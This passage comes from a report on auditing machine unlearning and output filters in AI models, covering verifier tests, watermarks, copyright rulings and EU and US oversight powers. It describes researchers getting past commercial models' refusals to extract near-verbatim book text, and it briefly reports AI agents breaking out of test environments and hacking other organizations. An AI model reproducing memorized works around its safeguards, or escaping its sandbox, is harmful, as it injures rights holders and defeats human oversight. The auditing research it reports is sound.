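Three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, often left too weak a signal. Tiwary and colleagues created a stronger one by training the unlearned model further, lowering the probability of the forget-set answers until $G$ reached about 6 while keeping $G$ near zero for retained answers. On the task of forgetting 20 authors, this extra training raised gradient ascent's auditability from 0.62 to 1.00 for the largest model.

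But a score of 6 means that each token has become about 400 times less probable on average, which is far more than removing a typical pretraining document should cause. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable, so a model retrained without that document would have a $G$ of about 0.02. The TOFU models were trained more intensively on their texts, so retraining them would produce a larger gap. For the newspaper's articles, though, a model actually retrained without them could get a worse audit score than a model that had merely learned to avoid them.

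The signal is therefore evidence of a targeted change, not of deletion. It measures how far the model has moved from the original, but a claim of unlearning is about how close the model is to the retrained reference. The signal can still expose a developer that did nothing, because its two models would be identical and the score would be zero.

The finished system that Tiwary and colleagues propose could have a perfect audit score even if the newspaper's articles influenced every draft, because the original model still writes the drafts. The developer also calculates the score, so the newspaper would need an auditor with access to both models to confirm it. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with the weights might use the artificial gap to extract the deleted data, which makes the method unsuitable for models that anyone can download.

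### Checking outputs or internal activity

A developer that answers an auditor's questions through its own service controls all the evidence the auditor sees. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested how a dishonest developer could exploit that control by submitting false claims of unlearning to three verifiers that rely on outputs. One verifier measures accuracy on the deleted data, one uses membership inference, and one compares answers from before and after the claimed unlearning. The verifiers accepted about 97% of the false claims, in which the outputs looked right but the model's internal representations, the activity between its input and its answer, had not changed.

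Zhou and colleagues then built a verifier that examines the internal activity directly:

1. It runs the original and submitted models on the deleted examples and on similar examples that the developer was supposed to keep.
2. It measures four kinds of change: which units are most active, how far the overall pattern of activity has moved, whether an example still has the same nearest neighbors, and how well it still fits among similar examples.
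3. It subtracts the average change in the kept examples from the average change in the deleted ones, so that a general drift in the model doesn't count.
4. It repeatedly shuffles which examples count as deleted, to learn how large a difference can arise by chance. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures show a strong enough effect.

The results cover requests to remove a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and requests to remove individual pictures.

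| Result | Whole class | Individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that output-based verifiers accepted | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| False claims that the representation-based verifier rejected | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Real unlearning runs that the representation-based verifier accepted | 98.9% | 94.9% |

The representation-based verifier also rejected at least 93% of models whose developer had only continued ordinary training or had unlearned the wrong data. An older verifier, which inspects the model's gradients, rejected only 16% of the false claims about whole classes and 80% of those about individual pictures, so inspecting a model's internals isn't enough by itself.

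In measuring the high acceptance rate for real unlearning, Zhou and colleagues counted a run as real if the developer had carried out a recognized unlearning method, including approximate ones. Goel and colleagues found that approximate methods can leave traces of the deleted data in language models. An accepted claim therefore shows that the developer made a change aimed at the requested data, but the change may not have removed the data completely.

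The verifier also often accepts claims when most, but not all, of the data has been removed. When the researchers removed only 75% of the requested data, it accepted 84% of claims about whole classes and 65% of claims about individual pictures. When they removed 25%, it accepted at most 7% of claims. If it worked equally well on language models, a developer that left 2,500 of the newspaper's articles in the model would probably pass.

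All of these tests used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. A language model's knowledge of an article overlaps with what it has learned from other reports of the same events, so internal changes may be harder to attribute to one article. The false claims in the tests also didn't involve altering the model's representations, but a developer could try to train a model to show the expected internal changes while keeping the data's influence. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be much harder than faking outputs, but their rejection rates don't measure that difficulty.

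The verifier also needs the genuine original and unlearned models and must run them in an environment that accurately reports their activity. Even then, it verifies only the model the developer submitted. Showing that the product runs the same weights requires a separate proof.

### What a certified guarantee lets a test detect

With certified unlearning, the developer promises that an unlearned model is statistically close to a retrained one, within limits $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Those numbers determine how well any test can tell the two apart:

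1. Every test divides possible models into those it flags as unlearned and those it does not. Call the flagged set $S$.
2. The false positive rate is the chance that a retrained model falls in $S$. The true positive rate is the chance that an unlearned model does.
3. The certified guarantee covers every possible set of models, including $S$. Therefore

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

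The guarantee also holds with the two kinds of model swapped. Applying that version to the models that the test does not flag gives another limit:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \text{false positive rate})$$

In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent result in terms of false positives and false negatives. The table shows the highest true positive rate that any test could reach at a 1% false positive rate and a $\delta$ of 0.00001.

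| Promised $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, even an auditor with unlimited computing power and the model's weights could do little better than guess. The guarantee doesn't rule out a nearly perfect test when $\varepsilon$ is 5. It applies only to tests of the final model alone, so it doesn't cover an auditor who also holds the original model and can compare the two.

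An auditor can disprove a claim by using the formula to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from test results. If a test flags 20% of unlearned models and only 1% of retrained ones, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log(0.20/0.01)$, or about 3, so a developer's claim of 0.1 is false. If the test finds no difference, the claim may be true, or the test may be too weak to detect one.

Estimating these error rates requires many models. Triantafillou and colleagues did it for a 2023 competition in which 1,121 teams tried to make a model forget some of the face photographs it was trained on. They repeatedly produced unlearned and retrained models and compared the two groups' outputs on each deleted photograph. They tried many rules for telling the groups apart and kept the most successful one, because unlearning has to withstand the strongest test. Retraining a large language model enough times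 to do this would be too expensive.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) replaces the retrained models with a guessing game. The auditor divides some candidate data into batches and trains a model on data that includes a random half of them, leaving the other half out of training. The auditor then unlearns the included batches. Using only the unlearned model, the auditor guesses whether each batch was used in training, and may skip uncertain ones. After perfect unlearning, about half of the guesses would be right. The more the share of correct guesses exceeds half, the higher the lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

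On an image classifier, two certified methods had very low bounds, while gradient ascent followed by ordinary training had a bound of about 80. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method with a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes that the model's loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), which is not true of neural networks. A data owner who receives a certificate should therefore ask whether its assumptions hold for the model.

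A low bound is weak evidence that unlearning worked. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a bound of about zero for one certified method even when they set its guaranteed $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, which would allow almost any difference. The real difference may have been small, or the test may have missed a larger one. Results also varied between tasks. The bound for gradient ascent was 0.17 on a small network trained on Shakespeare and about 80 on the image classifier.

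For the uncertified methods, the procedure took 50 rounds to calibrate the guesses and 10 more to test them, and each round required training a model and then running the unlearning method on it. The procedure is a practical way to test an unlearning algorithm on small models before a developer adopts it, but it can't check whether the developer has deleted the newspaper's articles from a particular model with 70 billion weights.

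### Markers that owners plant

Data owners who prepare before training can check for deletion themselves, using only a model's outputs. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for classifiers:

1. The owner adds a secret pattern to some examples, such as a few colored pixels in a picture, and gives those examples a randomly chosen label.
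2. A model trained on them learns to give that label whenever it encounters the pattern.
3. After asking for deletion, the owner adds the pattern to new examples and submits them to the model. If it often gives the secret label, the developer probably kept the data.

Suppose a model gives the secret label 10% of the time if it never trained on the marked examples and 80% of the time if it did. In 30 independent queries, the owner would expect to see the label about 3 times in the first case and 24 times in the second. If the owner accuses the developer only when the label appears at least 12 times, the chances of a false accusation and of a missed violation are each below 1 in 10,000.

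In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, 5% of users each marked half of their data, and 30 queries were enough to keep both error rates below 1 in 1,000. A leading defense against such patterns weakened the markers, but they still worked. The method requires each user to have enough data and to send queries anonymously, so that the developer can't give them special answers.

A surviving marker is much stronger evidence that unlearning failed than a missing marker is that it succeeded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that the marked examples are different data from the genuine ones. Retraining without any of the owner's data removes the influence of both. But approximate unlearning can make a model forget the marked examples much faster than the genuine ones, so an honest developer could remove the marker and wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the genuine examples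 too.

Wang and colleagues instead hide a secret signal, which they call a seed, in the genuine examples without changing their labels. During training, the model learns its ordinary task and a second task, which is to represent the whole example, including the seed. The owner can then train a separate program to detect the seed in the model's outputs. This ties the seed more closely to the data, but the developer has to add the second task to its training and carry it out honestly, so the method protects against cheating during unlearning but not during training.

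A newspaper has no labels to assign, so a watermark in the wording suits it better. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a different watermark and fine-tunes a language model on the marked texts. An owner can later prompt the model with material based on the owner's texts and measure how strongly the watermark appears in the answers. The score is designed to be about zero when the owner's data no longer influences the model, and to rise in proportion to the share of the data that still does. The owner doesn't need the model's weights or a retrained model for comparison.

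Watermarking helps when deleted and retained texts are similar. Lu and colleagues built a test collection of 8,000 scientific abstracts that included duplicates and paraphrases, with 20 subject areas standing in for data owners. In another experiment with paraphrased duplicates, watermark scores separated deleted from retained data, but a standard score based on the model's answers could not, even in a retrained model, because the model could answer from the similar texts that remained.

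A rival's report of the same event would not carry the newspaper's watermark, so it should not cause a false alarm. If the developer deleted the newspaper's own pages but missed an aggregator's copies, which would also carry the watermark, the watermark could remain in the model's answers, and the newspaper would rightly conclude that its text was still there.

Like the exam-question watermark, this one is designed for fine-tuning and changes the published wording. It also can't help with the existing model, because it was trained on unmarked articles.

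## Output filtering

Retraining is expensive and unlearning is hard to prove, so a developer who receives a complaint about a trained model may filter its outputs instead, which only keeps the data owner's text out of the answers.

### Where a filter can act

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the full text of one of the newspaper's articles. The developer has several chances to stop the answer:

1. Before the request reaches the model, software can look for a blocked name or title. It can also pass the request to a *classifier*, a smaller model that estimates how likely it is that the user wants protected text.
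2. The model may decline the request because the developer fine-tuned it on similar requests paired with refusals.
3. While the model writes, software can compare the answer with an index of protected works, and another classifier can score it.
4. If a check finds a problem, the software cuts off the answer, replaces it, or displays it with a link to the source.

Blocking a name is the simplest and crudest method. If a chatbot blocked the name of the person with the old forum post, it could no longer discuss anyone else with that name, and it might still print her address for a user who asked about the post without naming her. Classifiers can catch requests that a blocklist would miss, but they also block some harmless ones. Refusal training changes the weights, so it still applies when people download the model, but it makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them. *Extracting books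 from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 might refuse a request and later fulfill an identical one.

### GitHub Copilot's matching filter

GitHub has published some details of the filter in Copilot, its AI coding assistant. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), from June 2022 users could choose to block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. GitHub (2023) added a second option that shows users the suggestion and every repository that contains the matching code.

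GitHub Copilot's filter checks a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, so the filter doesn't protect a programmer who publishes code only on their own website. According to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, the filter also doesn't cover every Copilot product.

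The Copilot user or the user's employer chooses whether to block a match or display it, and the programmer who wrote the original code has no say. That may suit a programmer who mainly wants credit, but not one who wants the code left out.

To build a similar filter for news, a developer could remove the spaces from each article and store a hash of every run of 150 characters. An article of 4,000 non-space characters has 3,851 such runs, so 10,000 articles of that length produce about 38.5 million hashes. At 8 bytes each, the hashes take up roughly 300 megabytes, which is small enough to search while the model writes. The software hashes the latest 150 non-space characters of the answer and blocks the answer if that hash matches a stored one.

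The developer has to keep these fingerprints for as long as it runs the filter. Nobody can read an article from its fingerprint, but hashing protects short pieces of personal data poorly. Someone who obtained the hash of a ten-digit phone number could hash all 10 billion possibilities until one matched, unless the developer had mixed a secret key into the calculation. The stored hashes could therefore expose the phone numbers of people who asked the developer to forget them.

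The index also doesn't record who is entitled to use the words. If the newspaper printed a minister's statement in full, the filter would block that statement even when a user wanted it from the ministry's own website.

### Near-copies

A model can evade an exact-match filter by changing words often enough. Changing one word in every 20 leaves unbroken runs of 19 words, or roughly 95 characters not counting spaces. A filter that looks for matching runs of 150 characters would miss the copy, even though 95% of its words are the same as the original's.

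Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). The model still produced memorized text in slightly altered form, sometimes in response to prompts not designed to evade the filter.

More tolerant filters join matching runs that are close together, or measure how many short runs of words two texts share. Others convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and block answers whose numbers are close to an article's. Tiwary and colleagues' proposed comparison of original and unlearned models can also serve as a filter.

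A filter that tolerates more differences in wording also raises more false alarms. A filter based on meaning might catch a close paraphrase of the newspaper's scoop, but it could also block a rival's independent report of the same events. Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts, so the developer would have good reason to let the rival's report through.

### How much of a book gets through

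Ahmed and colleagues tested the safeguards of four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to get past those refusals.

The outputs were rarely perfect copies, so the researchers measured *near-verbatim recall*:

1. They found all the runs of words that the output and the book shared in the same order.
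2. They joined runs separated by no more than 2 words, then discarded any shorter than 20 words.
3. They joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, then discarded any shorter than 100 words.
4. They divided the number of matching words left, $m$, by the number of words in the book, $|B|$:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

A copy with one changed word in every 20 would score 95% on this measure. The 100-word minimum makes false alarms unlikely, but it also excludes short copies, so a 90-word news brief would score zero even if the model reproduced it perfectly.

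These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of asking for more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. They tested thirteen books, eleven of them still under copyright in the US. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the whole text of four, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War* or with the control, a novel published after the models were trained. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words, several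 times the length of a typical news article.

Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B. The highest figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary news articles, which far fewer websites have copied. But the figures understate what the models had memorized. GPT-4.1 always stopped by the end of the first chapter, yet it produced more when the researchers restarted it at the beginning of each later chapter.

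The safeguards had some effect. Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material, though the researchers found ways around this. They notified all four companies in September 2025, and three months later their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced the four that were tested, and these results don't show how well the newer models' safeguards work.

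### What a clean test can show

An auditor needs only ordinary access to a product to check whether it reproduces the newspaper's articles. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ prompts at random from the requests for news that users really send, and none of the answers contains a copied passage. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make the chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains is

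$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean prompts, the auditor can say the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If users send a million such requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the auditor would need 3 million clean prompts. A single failure among the $n$ prompts would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$.

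A low failure rate may not satisfy a court. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued the AI music company Suno over six songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA gathered its evidence by repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The Munich court held that Suno communicated the songs to the public even if only one attempt in 176 produced a match. At that average rate, an auditor who made 100 attempts would have a 57% chance of never seeing a match.

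The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. In the Harry Potter experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first complied on the 258th attempt to get past its refusals, and GPT-4.1 on the 5,179th. Suppose one such attempt in 5,000 succeeds. An auditor who made 300 attempts would have a 94% chance of seeing no failures and could correctly report a failure rate below 1%. A user who ran software to make 15,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding. Ordinary users rarely send prompts like these, so a random sample of their requests might not include any.

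A clean result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or the filter, which it can do without telling anyone. The result doesn't apply to other products built on the same model either. GitHub notes, for example, that some products with Copilot's code references can't block matches. If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor would also have to test the model without the filter.

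An auditor may be able to detect the filter by pasting a newspaper's article into the chatbot and asking it to repeat a passage. A model can copy text from its prompt whether or not it was trained on that text. If the chatbot refuses to repeat the passage but repeats passages from similar articles in other newspapers, it probably has a rule against the first newspaper's text.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

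An output filter might satisfy a newspaper that only wants to stop a chatbot from reprinting its articles, but it doesn't satisfy one that wants the developer to stop using them. Whether copyright law requires more than a filter depends partly on whether a model that has memorized a text is itself a copy of it. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on that question in November 2025.

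In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, but the High Court disagreed. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the court's test requires a model to store an actual copy of a work. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights stored none of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in IRIS, a legal newsletter).

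The Munich case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the answers to users. The court considered the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and didn't think the details of how memorization works mattered. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader.

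The rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence and applied different laws. GEMA could show the court lyrics that the model had produced. The London dispute was over two words in a British statute, and the judge had found that the model stored no pictures.

Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at Munich's higher regional court. Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* put the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. A win for Getty might have limited effect because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers abroad and only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK.

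The Munich court extended its reasoning in the Suno case in July 2026. It held that a model can contain a reproduction even if it keeps only part of a work's content, and compared this to an MP3 file, which also discards detail. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't cover memorization. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Suno can appeal the ruling.

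Under the Munich court's approach, a filter could end the copying in a model's answers but not in its weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) similarly argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorization happens during training, while the design of the whole system determines whether users receive the memorized text. In their view, a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law.

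*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, Wolters Kluwer's two-part critique of the OpenAI ruling, objects that GEMA's evidence showed what ChatGPT could be made to write, not what its weights contain. It proposes instead that developers be required to take reasonable precautions, such as filters and unlearning, and that users be held primarily responsible for the copies they elicit. The proposal is more convincing when a user has worked hard to get around a refusal than when a simple request produces the lyrics.

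*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that American courts will take a middle position and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. A good filter might then change a model's legal status without changing its weights, which could count as a copy if published for download.

Filters also affect what data owners can prove. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued Anthropic and Meta did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books, and that both judges remarked on this. A filter that blocks reproduced passages protects authors from copying, but it also hides some of the best evidence that a model memorized their work. An auditor who needs that evidence would have to test the model without its filter.

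A newspaper's text can also reach a chatbot's answers without being in the weights, because many chatbots look up current articles on the web. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's highest court that such reuse can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes the opinion as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Unlearning wouldn't prevent this reproduction, because the text comes from the live page. The developer would need to filter the answers or stop retrieving the articles.

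### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

Data owners can also negotiate for suppression. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, and in January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement on part of the dispute. Under it, Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the safeguards aren't working, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond.

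The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics. The publishers had also asked the judge to stop such training while the case continued, and she refused in March 2025.

Similar terms would help the newspaper where a one-time test can't, because the developer's duty would continue when it replaced the model. The newspaper could run its own tests and report any failures, but it would still depend on the developer to investigate them honestly. The agreement also wouldn't let the newspaper find out whether its articles were in the training data.

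## Auditors' access, powers and incentives

The strongest tests of a developer's claims require material that normally only the developer has, such as the weights, the model from before a change, or the training records. A few developers publish this material, but someone needs the legal power to demand it from the rest. In the EU, mainly regulators have that power, while in the US most inspections of training data have happened through lawsuits.

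### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers, which are to evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing to provide information.

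The European Commission adopted the final procedure for using these powers on July 20, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under it, the Commission may ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it, and to have the same access as the developer's own employees. That would be enough for almost any test of a finished model.

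The regulation's list of access types doesn't mention training data. Employee-level access might include it, but nobody has tested that reading. The more obvious route is the Commission's separate power under the AI Act to request documents and other information. An auditor using that route would still have to determine whether the developer had handed over everything.

Two of the rules make cheating harder. Developers may not impose technical limits that interfere with an evaluation, and the Commission can make them switch off any logging that would record what its evaluators do. Without logs of the test prompts, a developer can't easily prepare special answers to them.

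The rules are less helpful to a newspaper that wants an investigation. The regulation mentions complaints only from companies that build products on someone else's model. The newspaper could still write to the AI Office, but the office has said it won't check whether a developer used particular works. The rules on access also don't require developers to keep old versions of their models, so the "before" model may be gone by the time an evaluator asks for it.

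According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation ends, and a request for documents or model access restarts the five-year period. If a developer last broke the rules in September 2026 and the Commission requested documents in September 2030, the Commission would have until September 2035 to impose a fine. Further requests could extend the deadline to September 2036, or later if a court case paused the five-year period.

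There is no public sign that the Commission has used these powers to look for opted-out or deleted data inside a model. Some of its information requests in August concerned copyright, but those requests weren't evaluations. Its best-known inquiry is about security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January because their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. On December 4, a Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

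A second procedure, for AI systems instead of models, was still a draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the procedure applies to products such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. Output filters are part of such systems, but the draft deals with fines and access to evidence and wouldn't require anyone to filter a newspaper's text.

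### Data protection authorities

National data protection authorities have had strong powers for longer. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can carry out audits, demand any information they need, enter a company's premises and examine its equipment. They can also order a company to erase data or stop using it. Anyone whose personal data is involved, for example in an old forum post, can complain to them, but a newspaper has no such right over its articles.

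Authorities rarely impose penalties. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. No authority appears to have published a decision based on testing whether a language model's weights still contained data that the developer had promised to delete.

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on web scraping, adopted on July 7, 2026, would give authorities clearer standards to check against. A short summary that the board published in October recommends that developers avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). A developer that hires another company to scrape is typically still responsible under the GDPR,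 because it decides how and why the scraping happens. The guidelines also cover developers that reuse a dataset someone else scraped and companies that only fine-tune a model.

An authority could compare a developer's crawl records with archived copies of robots.txt without inspecting the model. But the guidelines protect people whose personal data is on a site, and robots.txt records only what the site's operator wants. A forum's operator may allow every crawler even if someone who posted their address there would object. The consultation on the guidelines closed on October 30, so their text may still change.

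### What the data omnibus would change

The EU is also considering making it easier to train AI on personal data. The data omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would add an article on AI to the GDPR. Under the position that member states agreed on October 21, 2026, developers could train on personal data without consent by relying on their "legitimate interest". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already do this, although its legality has been disputed.

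Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law meant to be neutral. A compromise text from early October added a right to object to AI training. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result "digital expropriation". Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final law.

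If the amendment passed, people would find it harder to demand erasure on the grounds that the training was unlawful, and would have to rely more on objecting. An objection made after training would not by itself remove anything from the trained weights. The amendment covers when developers may train and does not address what authorities may inspect.

### Inspections in US lawsuits

In the US, a data owner who sues can see training data through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and couldn't bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the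 data.

The New York Times and the Daily News used two virtual machines that OpenAI set up to search its data for their articles. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the saved work on one of the machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the work, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

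A search like this can show that an article was in the data, which is hard to show by testing a finished model. But the developer still chooses and runs the computers, and the inspectors see only the data it loads onto them. The newspapers would have been better protected if they could have kept a copy of their search results under seal. Only people who can afford to sue can use discovery, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from telling other data owners what they found.

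### What companies have had to destroy

A regulator that finds a violation also has to decide what the developer must do about it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, has several times made companies delete whole models. It required this of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It also required it of WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which collected data from children through its Kurbo app without their parents' consent, and of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters but wrongly flagged customers.

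In a different kind of case, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

| Case | What the company had to destroy | How it had to confirm this |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data taken without consent, and face recognition models trained on users' photos | Sworn statement to the FTC |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without consent, and any models built with it | Sworn statement to the FTC |
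| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition photos, and any models derived from them; it also had to tell outside companies to delete theirs | Sworn statement to the FTC |
| Anthropic settlement, 2025 | The pirated book files and copies made from them | Written certification |

Deleting a whole model avoids the difficulties of unlearning, because nobody has to work out whether one person's influence remains. An inspector can check that the company's products no longer use the model, but showing that no copy survives on a backup drive is much harder. All three FTC orders relied mainly on the company's word, backed by the threat of prosecution for lying, and none required an outside expert to test whether the models were gone.

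The FTC orders also came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the agency could have forced deletion on a company that contested it. The models were narrow tools. If the dispute were over one newspaper's articles, a regulator would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

The Anthropic settlement required the company to pay authors and delete its stored copies of their books, but not to remove the books from any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the stored files were the main problem. The settlement covered only past conduct and left open any claims about what the models might output.

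### How often an auditor should test

A regulator can't test every deletion, and a developer that knows this may delete data less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues study the problem as a game between an operator, who runs the model, and an auditor. The operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the $\varepsilon$ of certified unlearning. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a closer match to a retrained model. The auditor chooses the number of tests, $m$.

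Thorough unlearning makes the model worse. Lin and colleagues put the operator's loss at

$$\frac{G\eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the training data that people have asked to delete and $G$ is a constant that depends on the model. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the loss, and doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it. If the auditor catches the operator, the operator pays a fine $p$ and has to unlearn again to a required standard. The chance of being caught is

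$$1 - e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

The auditor wants thorough unlearning, but also values income from fines and has to pay a cost $c$ for each test. In the basic version of the game, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Extra tests therefore can't influence how well the operator unlearns, and the auditor simply picks the number that brings in the most fine income after costs:

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(\frac{p\varepsilon}{c}\right)$$

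If $p\varepsilon$ is no greater than $c$, the auditor does no testing. With a fine 20 times the cost of a test, the formula gives these results, where a fraction means an average over many audits:

| Operator's $\varepsilon$ | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

Each test is more likely to expose an operator who barely unlearns, so the auditor needs fewer tests against one. When more people ask for deletion, thorough unlearning costs the operator more, so it unlearns less thoroughly. If fines are high and there are already many requests, the auditor can then run fewer tests as requests increase and still catch more violations. In the paper's simulations, with a fine 30 times the cost of a test, this began once people had asked to delete 3.7% of the data. If fines are low, the auditor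 should always test more as requests increase.

The auditor saves money because the operator is behaving worse, so the result doesn't mean that people's data is safer with fewer tests. Lin and colleagues suggest that their model could help explain why China, with high fines, has reduced audits while some EU countries have increased them. They claim only that the pattern is consistent with their model, and governments have many other reasons to change how often they audit.

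### The case for announcing audits

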